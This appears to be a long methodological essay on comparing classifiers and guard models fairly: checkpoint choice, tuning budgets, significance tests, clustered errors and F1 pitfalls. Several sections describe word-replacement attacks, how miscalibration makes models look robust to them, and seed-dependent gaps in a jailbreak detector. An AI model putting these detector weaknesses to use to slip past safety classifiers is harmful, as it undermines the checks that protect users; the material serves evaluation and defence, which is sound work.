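Two papers that choose checkpoints differently can't be compared on these sets. If one paper reports BERT, chosen on MNLI, and another reports a new method, chosen on part of the adversarial set, the new method will lead by 7.1 points on average on the numerical set even if it makes no difference. If scores are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table, it would come out ahead in about 95% of comparisons between single runs and in practically all comparisons between averages of ten runs. A reader can't subtract the advantage afterwards,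 because it is 7.1 points on one set, 2.7 on another and 0.1 on a third, and these figures are for BERT-base only. Comparing the methods requires applying the same selection rule to both, which takes little compute if the authors have kept their checkpoints.

### Tuning effort

Tuning means training a classifier under several groups of settings and keeping the one with the best development score. The more settings someone tries, the higher that best score tends to be. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting it as a function of the number of trials, which they call expected validation performance. If the experimenter draws the settings at random, the expected best score after $n$ trials is

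$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V\le v)^n - P(V<v)^n\big)$$

$P(V \le v)$ is the share of all the settings tried that scored $v$ or less. Raising it to the power $n$ gives the probability that all $n$ trials scored $v$ or less. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best trial scored exactly $v$.

For example, suppose that five random settings give a new method development accuracies of 66, 68, 70, 71 and 72%. An older method is one point better under every setting, with 67, 69, 71, 72 and 73%. With two trials, the new method's best score is 72% with a probability of 1 − (4/5)² = 36%, and working out the other scores in the same way gives an expected best of 70.6%. For one to five trials, the expected best scores are:

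| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 69.4 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| Older method | 70.4 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The older method scores one point higher than the new one whenever both are tuned with the same number of settings. But if the new method's developers try five settings for their own method and only one for the older method, they should expect to report 71.6% for the new method and 70.4% for the older one, making the worse method appear 1.2 points better.

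Dodge and colleagues found that the number of trials also changes which model scores higher in real comparisons. They tried 50 random settings for each of two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on word counts and a small neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more. They also repeated a published comparison of inference models, giving each model the same number of trials. The simplest baseline needed about two trials to match its published accuracy, while the paper's proposed model needed about 20. With many trials, every model did substantially better than its published score.

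Giving each model the same number of hyperparameter trials is not necessarily fair. One logistic regression took 1.6 seconds to train and one neural network took 39 seconds, though on different hardware, so equal time would allow many more trials of the logistic regression. Researchers also have years of experience with which settings to try for a familiar method. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple approach can make such a comparison fair.

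Still, a comparison with unequal tuning budgets can support a conclusion if the method with less tuning wins, because more tuning would only have increased its lead. Otherwise, the lead could come from the method, the tuning or both. Readers need to know the budgets to tell which case applies. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

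The effect of tuning on an adversarial test score depends on which score the developers used to choose settings. If they used MNLI accuracy, the low correlations suggest that extra trials would bring little advantage on HANS, as long as none of the runs had failed. If they used HANS accuracy, the best of 40 runs would on average be 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, even if the settings made no difference. For BERT-base, with a standard deviation of 1.51 points, that is a gain of about 3.3 points from luck.

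### Confidence and the search for an attack

When researchers run a new attack on each classifier, the result depends on how well the attack can search. Many attacks try word changes and keep those that most reduce the classifier's confidence, until its answer changes. If the confidence hardly moves, the attack cannot tell which changes to keep.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this can make a classifier look robust. A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each class $c$ and converts these scores into probabilities, which depend on a number $T$ called the temperature:

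$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

A low temperature pushes the probability of the top class towards 100%, and a high one makes all classes almost equally likely. Neither changes which class is on top, so the classifier's answers stay the same. Suppose there are two classes and replacing a word reduces the difference between their raw scores from 2 to 1. At a temperature of 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%, and the attack can detect that the replacement helped. At a temperature of 0.05, both confidences are above 99.999999%, so the attack can barely detect the same progress.

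Raina and colleagues measured the effect on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews. The attack was TextFooler:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 17.8% | not applied |
| The same classifier with a very low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT, a method of training against attacks | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

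Changing the temperature tripled accuracy under attack without changing the label the classifier gave to any text. The researchers recalibrated the classifier by choosing a new temperature at which its confidence matched its accuracy on ordinary labelled texts. They attacked this recalibrated copy and then gave the resulting texts to the original classifier, which misclassified as many as the standard classifier had.

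This can happen by accident, as it did with DDi-AT. The method is meant to make classifiers more robust, but one step in its training procedure also makes them extremely confident. Recalibration shrank its lead over standard training from almost 39 points to about half a point. Training with more seeds would not have uncovered the problem, because the reported spread of the inflated score was only 1.7 points.

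Recalibration did not work on classifiers with very low confidence, so the researchers had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often. Training at a temperature of 200 produced a real but smaller improvement. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration and lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point.

Fixed test sets don't have this problem, since rescaling doesn't change the classifier's answers. They also have no attack budget, which limits how many attempts the attacker may make and how much it may change the text. A larger budget raises the attack success rate, and it can also widen or narrow the gap between two classifiers. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of fooling classifier A and a 5% chance of fooling B, ten attempts fool A on 18% of texts and B on 40%. After 50 attempts, the rates are 64% and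 92%, and after 200 they are 98% and almost 100%. The gap is therefore about 22 points after 10 attempts, 29 after 50 and 2 after 200.

### Prompt wording for guard models

Most guard models are language models that read an instruction together with the text they have to classify, so the wording of the instruction is one more setting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, five guard models classified the same 1,445 prompts under seven instruction styles. One was a minimal generic style, and the others were the formats of particular guard models:

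| Guard model | Accuracy in its own style | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% |

Qwen3Guard beats Granite-Guardian by at least 3.8 points in all seven prompt styles, so wording can't explain its lead. The order of ShieldGemma-2B and LlamaGuard-3-1B does depend on the style. ShieldGemma leads in four of the seven, by 10.2 points in one of them, but trails by 10.7 points in the generic style. Using each model's own format is a reasonable rule and puts ShieldGemma 3 points ahead. Picking the best style for each model would increase that lead to 6.9 points, but that amounts to tuning on the test set.

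Randomness in the models' answers, rather than wording, may explain the small ranges at the top of the table. Each model answered each prompt only once per style, and repeating a style might change accuracy by a similar amount.

It also suggests that a model with steady scores across styles may generalise better to new attacks. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only five models, and the steadiest, Qwen3Guard, is a counterexample. Its score varied by only 1 point across styles but was 57 points lower on newly written prompts than on public ones.

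Rewording the text being classified is a different test from changing the settings, because it changes the test items. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' safety scores also shifted when researchers paraphrased a response, and that smaller models were less consistent than larger ones.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

Researchers disagree about whether results like these show a weakness of the model or a fault in the way they read its answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence for a weakness. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task moved by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points, so the extreme cases are far from typical.

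Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks, worded in 12 ways, and scored the answers by two methods. The older method, used for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. If the model would have begun with a phrase such as "The correct option is", those probabilities may not match the answer it would have written. In the newer method, the model writes freely and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer matches the correct one.

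On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between wordings for four open models rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary, since a careful program that recognises equivalent expressions gave equally stable results on a mathematics benchmark.

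A more recent error shows how a scoring rule can create a gap between two models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that ignored the answer line requested in the prompt and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. It therefore penalized models that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. The researchers first reported a gain of 29.8 points for a fine-tuned model, but withdrew it after finding that the scorer had produced it.

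Hua and colleagues make a good case that bad scoring exaggerates sensitivity to wording, but their data show that some sensitivity remains. People checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 wordings. The verdict was the same under every wording for 86% of the science questions, but for only 52% of the questions from GPQA, a very difficult set. Changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average, as they do between seeds on MNLI, but they might not cancel out on a test set of similar items.

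The wording of a judge's prompt matters more when there is no correct answer to compare with. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one judge model to label the responses of six language models as harmful or not, with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from simple rewording, which moved the rate by 10.8 points on average, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 versions. Hua and colleagues' judge only had to check whether an answer matched a given solution, while a safety judge has to decide what counts as harmful. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two results.

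It is still disputed how much of the variation in guard models' scores comes from the models and how much from the scoring program. The program could not interpret Nemotron-Safety-8B's answers to 13% to 21% of prompts, so it may account for part of that model's variation between styles. However, a user who relies on a similar program would have the same problem, and would be right to count an unreadable verdict as a failure. The study does not report the share of uninterpretable answers for ShieldGemma-2B, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 20.7-point range is due to the model.

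### Reference examples

Some detectors need stored examples as well as a trained model. MTK, a detector of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a language model's safety training), compares the model's internal activations on a new prompt with its activations on 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. It flags the new prompt if the pattern of similarities is unusual for a harmless one. The choice of reference prompts is a setting too, but it is easy to overlook because MTK's published code selects them at random.

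Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, reran MTK with 50 seeds on each of four language models. Each seed determined the reference prompts, the sample of attack prompts and the random parts of the final classifier. Average AUC over 12 kinds of attack changed relatively little. But on Mistral, MTK detected anywhere from 0% to 100% of the prompts from one kind of attack, SAA, depending on the seed. When the researchers kept the attack prompts and the classifier's randomness fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, the share detected still ranged from 0% to 100%. It was 100% with the seed in the published code, while the median over the 50 seeds was 30%.

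SAA prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters added to it, so they receive similar scores. A small shift in those scores can move nearly all the prompts across the decision threshold at once. Results on HANS are unstable for the same reason.

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the reference prompts deliberately, replacing 200 of the 800 malicious ones with prompts that resembled SAA attacks. On Llama-3, this raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2%. On Mistral, the SAA-like prompts lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5%.

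These experiments show that the choice of reference prompts can determine whether a detector catches a whole class of attacks. They don't show that this choice is usually the largest source of variation, because the differences between random reference sets did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of attack prompts. Fomin's probes depend on which training examples were used but not on a seed, so comparing such detectors over many seeds would not measure this variation unless each seed also drew new examples.

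## Accuracy gaps and the number of test examples

Any classifier tested on the 1,000 items in the first round of Adversarial NLI would probably score a little higher or lower on another 1,000 written by the same rules. This uncertainty from testing on one set of items rather than another is called item-sampling error. On test sets of a thousand items or fewer, it is often larger than the accuracy gap between two classifiers.

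### Why more seeds don't help

Suppose a classifier would get 60% of all possible items of some kind right, but scores 66% on a test set of 150 that happens to contain a larger share of easy ones. Training it again with 100 seeds and averaging the scores gives a precise estimate of how the training method does on these 150 items, but the average will still be near 66% because every run is tested on the same items. The run-to-run standard deviation doesn't measure this error either. Fomin's probes give the same result on every run, so their standard deviation is zero however few prompts the test set contains.

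In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer to a given question, so repeating the test reproduces B's lead. But the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one draw of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is unremarkable. This item-sampling error is irrelevant only if no other questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions.

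### The binomial standard error

An accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many items. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 4.0 points for 150 items and 1.5 points for 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 52% to 68% with 150 items and from 57% to 63% with 1,000. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 34% on a set of 145 new prompts, which is close to the smaller size, and the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI have 1,000 test items each.

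If two classifiers are tested on separate sets of texts, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. In the invented example from the first section, where A scores 71.2% and B 69.8% on 1,000 texts, this comes to 2.0 points, more than the 1.4-point gap. But the formula does not account for A and B being tested on the same texts.

### Counting the disagreements

Items that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, are no help in deciding which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If $n_A$ is the number of items that only A gets right and $n_B$ the number that only B gets right, the test statistic is

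$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

If the two classifiers are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss between them. Over 100 items, the difference $n_A - n_B$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so a difference of 20 is two standard deviations. The conventional 5% threshold is 1.96 standard deviations, or a $\chi^2$ of $1.96^2 = 3.84$. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) prints the formula with proportions, but the formula gives the right value only with counts.

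The same 2-point gap on 1,000 items can fall on either side of the threshold:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 60 | 110 |
| Only B right | 40 | 90 |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| $\chi^2$ | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| p-value | 0.046 | 0.16 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.0 to 4.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, between two equally good classifiers. The result for 60 against 40 is borderline. An exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.057, so whether the gap counts as significant depends on which version is used.

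In the invented example, A leads by 14 texts. That lead would be significant only if there were at most 50 texts that one classifier got right and the other got wrong, for example if A alone was right on 32 and B alone on 18. Two BERT classifiers that differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree on 7.8% of HANS items, or 78 in every 1,000. Classifiers trained with different methods would probably disagree at least as often, which would leave A's lead well short of significance. Readers can't run the test with only the two totals. Even a significant result would apply only to these two checkpoints.

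### How small a gap a test set can detect

A gap that isn't significant may still be real. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a true gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest gap that reaches this level is the minimum detectable difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for it. For classifiers that always answer an item the same way, it reduces to

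$$\delta \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of items that exactly one classifier gets right. The 1.96 is for a 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 for 80% power.

| Share that exactly one gets right | 150 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 4.0 points |

Detecting a true gap of 1.4 points would take about 4,000 items if $d$ is 10%, and 8,000 if it is 20%. Miller's example assumes a gap of 3 points and the equivalent of $d$ = 11%. Detecting that gap takes 969 questions, which suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000.

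Card and colleagues checked whether standard test sets were large enough for the improvements that researchers claimed on them. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE. They also obtained the answers of ten strong models and used them to predict how often two models would agree. The minimum detectable differences below are for a comparison with the best model of May 2020:

| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
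|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the improvements would have been significant if tested.

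These figures are for models that were right more than 90% of the time and so could rarely disagree. The MNLI figure implies that only one of the two models was right on just 5% or 6% of the items. Classifiers that score 60% on an adversarial set usually disagree on more items, so detecting the same gap takes more items on an adversarial set than on a standard one.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If classifiers A and B disagree on 10% of 1,000 items, only gaps of about 2 points or more are significant. If A is truly better by 1 point, every significant result in its favour will show at least about twice the true gap, and a few significant results will favour B. When researchers publish only significant results, readers see mostly exaggerated gaps.

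### Resampling the test set

The bootstrap estimates item-sampling error without a formula. A program draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It computes the gap on this new set and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The standard deviation of these gaps estimates the standard error. For a paired comparison, the program must keep both classifiers' answers to each item together.

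When the disagreements split 60 to 40 in A's favor, B comes out ahead in about 2% of the resampled sets. When they split 110 to 90, B comes out ahead in about 7%. Wang shows that for accuracy, the bootstrap and McNemar's coin-toss reasoning give nearly the same answer, because both depend on $(n_A - n_B)/\sqrt{n_A + n_B}$. Unless the score or the sampling scheme is complicated, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a test with many questions, because the ordinary standard error formula already works.

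Resampling one classifier's answers doesn't show how much its score would vary if it were retrained. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) measured both kinds of variation for classifiers of sentiment, fake news and yes-or-no questions, with test sets of 969 to 1,635 items. Resampling gave standard deviations for F1 that were mostly 1.5 points or less. When BERT and similar models were retrained with 100 seeds, the standard deviation of F1 was above 7.5 points in 9 of 11 cases. Failed runs probably explain some of this larger variation. In the resampling experiment, one RoBERTa classifier had a recall of exactly 50% with no spread, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same one of two answers.

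### Items that share a template or a source

The binomial formula and the simple bootstrap assume that test items are independent draws. Items from the same HANS template violate this assumption, since a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the rest wrong too. The earlier calculation of the effective number of independent items measured how answers change together across retraining runs. Here the classifier is fixed, and the question is how the results would change with new templates.

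Clustered standard errors allow for this by first adding up the results within each group of related items. If $D_c$ is the number of items in group $c$ that only A gets right minus the number that only B gets right, $n_c$ is the size of the group and $\bar{d}$ is the overall gap, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (D_c - n_c\bar{d})^2}$$

Suppose the 1,000 items in the earlier example, with its 60 against 40 disagreements, come from 20 templates of 50 items each. If the 60 items that only A gets right come from three templates, 20 from each, and the 40 that only B gets right come from two others, the standard error rises from 1.0 point to 4.5 points, because A is ahead on only three templates and B on two.

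Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on real evaluations. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised it by only 10%. How much difference it makes depends on the size of the groups and on how alike the answers within them are. If each group has $m$ items and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

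$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. BERT-base averaged 62.3% on it, with a binomial standard error of 0.28 points. A correlation of only 0.1 between items from the same template would make the standard error ten times as large. Correcting for this correlation is unnecessary if the claim is only about these 30 templates, since filling them with new nouns and verbs would hardly change the score. But a claim about lexical overlap in general needs the correction, because the templates are then the sample, and HANS has only five templates per shortcut in which the shortcut fails.

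*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the number of templates affects the variability of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider with ten templates, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Qiu got close to 95% by using other problems to estimate beforehand the correlation between problems from the same template. Templates for classifier tests may be more or less alike than these, but having too few of them causes the same problem.

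### Small sets and extreme scores

The 1.96 in a confidence interval comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when a test has few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items. Simple bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were clustered intervals on small sets.

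The failure is easiest to see when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a guard model flags all 50 unsafe prompts in a test, the binomial standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single accuracies, runs from 93% to 100%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which initially treat every accuracy as equally likely and give almost the same result here.

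Scores in the middle are less of a problem. For 34% on 145 prompts, the ordinary interval is 26.3% to 41.7% and the Wilson interval is 26.8% to 42.0%. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so their averages include many extreme cases. They deliberately don't give a number of items above which the approximation is safe. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and does no worse on large sets, so there is little reason not to use it. For a paired comparison with few disagreements, the exact version of McNemar's test avoids the normal approximation.

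### What carries over from language models

Recent work on this subject mostly concerns language models that write their answers, and these can answer the same question differently each time. Wang, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and later revised, separates the two sources of error:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from differences among a model's answers to the same question. In comparisons of language models, prediction variance was usually larger. When it is, averaging several answers to each question makes much smaller accuracy gaps detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant with one answer per question, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

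A classifier that always gives the same label to the same text has no prediction variance, so only more test examples or a paired comparison can reduce the error in an accuracy gap. Retraining does add randomness, but a new seed can change many answers at once, and Wang's method of estimating prediction variance assumes that answers vary independently. Guard models that generate their verdicts with some randomness are closer to Wang's case, and averaging their results over repeated runs does reduce the error.

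When the answers to individual items aren't available, Wang also suggests a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. For classifiers with fixed answers, this assumes that exactly one is right on a share $p(1-p)$ of the items, or 24% at an accuracy of 60%. Two BERT runs disagree on only 7.8% of HANS items, so the rule would overestimate the standard error of their gap by a factor of about 1.7. For two classifiers whose errors are unrelated, the share would be 48%, and the rule would underestimate the standard error. Wang explains the rule with a model in which every answer is a new random draw, so it's only a rough starting point for classifiers with fixed answers, and counting their disagreements is better.

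Item-sampling error can leave the order of models on a leaderboard uncertain. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ranked ten language models on two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval (805). A language model judge compared each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. Ayyagari ran the judge ten times and resampled both the prompts and the judge's runs. Two neighbouring models counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the resampled sets. With the main judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval. Across all four judges, the number ranged from two to seven.

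The judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but this hardly affected the result. When Ayyagari averaged the main judge's runs and resampled only the prompts, the same numbers of pairs, six and four, remained unresolved. This second calculation is the relevant one for classifiers with fixed outputs, because only the choice of prompts varies. The counts of six and four don't carry over to classifiers, since they depend on how close in ability the ten models were. "Unresolved" means that 500 or 805 prompts were too few to rank two models, which may still differ in ability.

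### New examples for a set aimed at one model

All these calculations treat the test items as random draws from a much larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This population is easy to imagine for a standard test set. For the third round of Adversarial NLI, it consists of the pairs that similar writers would produce against a particular group of RoBERTa models and that would fool those models. The standard error describes only the variation across new draws from that population.

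BERT's lead over RoBERTa in that round was 6.7 points. Even without pairing, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so BERT would almost certainly keep its lead on another 1,200 items written against the same RoBERTa models. BERT had no such lead in the first round, where the writers tried to fool BERT. A significance test can't show whether BERT led because the writers targeted RoBERTa or because BERT is better at reading, since either advantage would persist on new items made the same way.

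The extreme case is the BERT model that writers attacked in the first round. It scored 0%, so its binomial standard error is also zero. In this case the standard error is accurate, because a new item would enter the test set only if this checkpoint got it wrong.

"The same way" could also mean with the same writers or with new ones. After training on all three rounds, the BERT model of Nie and colleagues scored about 4 points lower on items by new writers than on the whole test set. For a claim about new writers, the number of writers matters as well as the number of items, because each writer's items form a cluster.

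When researchers attack two classifiers, A and B, separately, the classifiers are tested on different texts, but their results can still be paired by original text. McNemar's test then compares the number of originals that only A still labels correctly after the attack with the number that only B does. To make new examples in the same way, researchers would put new originals through the same attack with the same budget.

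## What moves an F1 score, and how to read a small F1 gap

The standard error formula for accuracy does not apply to F1, the usual score for guard models and hate speech detectors, because F1, unlike accuracy, is not an average over test items. F1 also depends on the share of unsafe texts in the test set, the cut-off for calling a text unsafe, and how researchers combine results from several classes or datasets. Any of these can create, hide or reverse a gap of a few points.

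### F1 in counts

Written in counts, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose a test set has 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts, and a classifier catches 80 of the unsafe ones and gives 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 160/200 = 0.800. If it catches two more unsafe texts, F1 rises to 164/202 = 0.812. If it gives two fewer false alarms instead, F1 rises only to 160/198 = 0.808. Accuracy goes from 80% to 81% either way. How much a correct answer adds to F1 therefore depends on whether the text is safe or unsafe and on all the other answers, so F1 is not an average of per-item scores.

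True negatives don't appear in the formula at all. If someone adds 1,000 easy safe texts and the classifier gets them all right, accuracy rises to 96.7% and F1 stays at 0.800. Putting this F1 into the accuracy formula with 1,200 items would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is far too small. A linear approximation of how each item affects F1 gives

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2\,TP+FP+FN}}$$

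or 3.1 points, with or without the easy texts.

### Class balance

A classifier with a recall of 0.8 that flags 10% of safe texts gets very different F1 scores depending on how common unsafe texts are:

| Share of unsafe texts | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

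F1 falls because false alarms increasingly outnumber the unsafe texts the classifier catches. F1 scores from test sets with different class balances are therefore not comparable.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, also called TRACE, that uses a language model's internal activations to flag harmful responses while the model is still generating them. On responses by Qwen3-8B, the detector has an F1 of 0.837 on the WildGuard dataset, which shares its name with the guard model, and 0.935 on the S-Eval dataset. Class balance accounts for about 8 of the 10 points between these scores, so the gap overstates how much easier S-Eval is. Harmful responses make up 53% of S-Eval and 16% of WildGuard. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as on WildGuard, TRACE would have an F1 of 0.919 at S-Eval's balance.

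Balance can also change which detector leads. Garg and colleagues compare TRACE with an older detector, Kelp. Kelp's counts below follow from its reported F1 and false-alarm rate:

| WildGuard dataset, Qwen3-8B | TRACE | Kelp |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught, of 284 | 251 (88.4%) | 263 (92.6%) |
| Safe responses flagged, of 1,441 | 65 (4.5%) | 108 (7.5%) |
| F1 on this dataset | 0.837 | 0.803 |
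| F1 at the same rates if half the responses were harmful | 0.916 | 0.926 |

TRACE leads by 3.4 points on this dataset. If each detector's two rates stayed the same, Kelp would lead on any dataset where more than about 37% of responses were harmful. To judge which detector is better, we need some idea of how common harmful responses will be and how serious each kind of error is.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro recall, the plain average of each class's recall, doesn't depend on class balance. Macro recall is 91.9% for TRACE and 92.6% for Kelp. It gives both classes equal weight, which suits some uses and not others.

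### Test sets with only one class

Some adversarial test sets contain only attacks. A classifier can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is 1 as long as it flags anything, and F1 depends on recall alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

This formula stretches recall gaps at the bottom of the scale and shrinks them at the top. The same 5-point gap in recall becomes:

| Recall of the two classifiers | F1 of the two classifiers | F1 gap |
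|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 18.2% and 26.1% | 7.9 points |
| 50% and 55% | 66.7% and 71.0% | 4.3 points |
| 90% and 95% | 94.7% and 97.4% | 2.7 points |

Recall is easier to interpret here, and it has the ordinary binomial standard error. It still has to be paired with a test on safe texts, since a classifier that flags everything gets perfect recall on attacks. On a set with only harmless texts, F1 is zero if the classifier raises any false alarms and undefined if it raises none. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore reports accuracy for its set of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues.

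### The decision threshold

Most classifiers produce a probability that a text is unsafe and flag the text if this exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5. Suppose classifiers A and B rank the 200 texts from the first example in the same order, but B assigns lower probabilities. A flags the top 100 texts, of which 80 are unsafe, and has an F1 of 0.800. B flags only the top 70, of which 62 are unsafe, so its F1 is 124/170 = 0.729. The 7-point gap would disappear if B's cut-off were lowered so that it flagged the same 100 texts. A shift of all the scores in one direction can cause a gap like this. The temperature changes that disrupted word-replacement attacks can't do so with two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, because they never move a probability across 0.5.

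The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well a classifier ranks examples and requires no cut-off. It summarises the classifier's precision across all levels of recall. Like F1, it depends on class balance, but a shift in confidence that preserves the ranking doesn't affect it.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, guard models with a high AUPRC do not always have a high F1. ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 90.94 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts with responses, but an F1 of only 26.19. Judging by how the researchers selected the responses, about half are unsafe, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 67. ShieldGemma ranks the responses well, but 0.5 is a very poor cut-off for it. On the ToxicChat dataset, Qwen3Guard 8B has a higher AUPRC than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard (89.79 against 84.52), but a much lower F1 (68.87 against 77.55).

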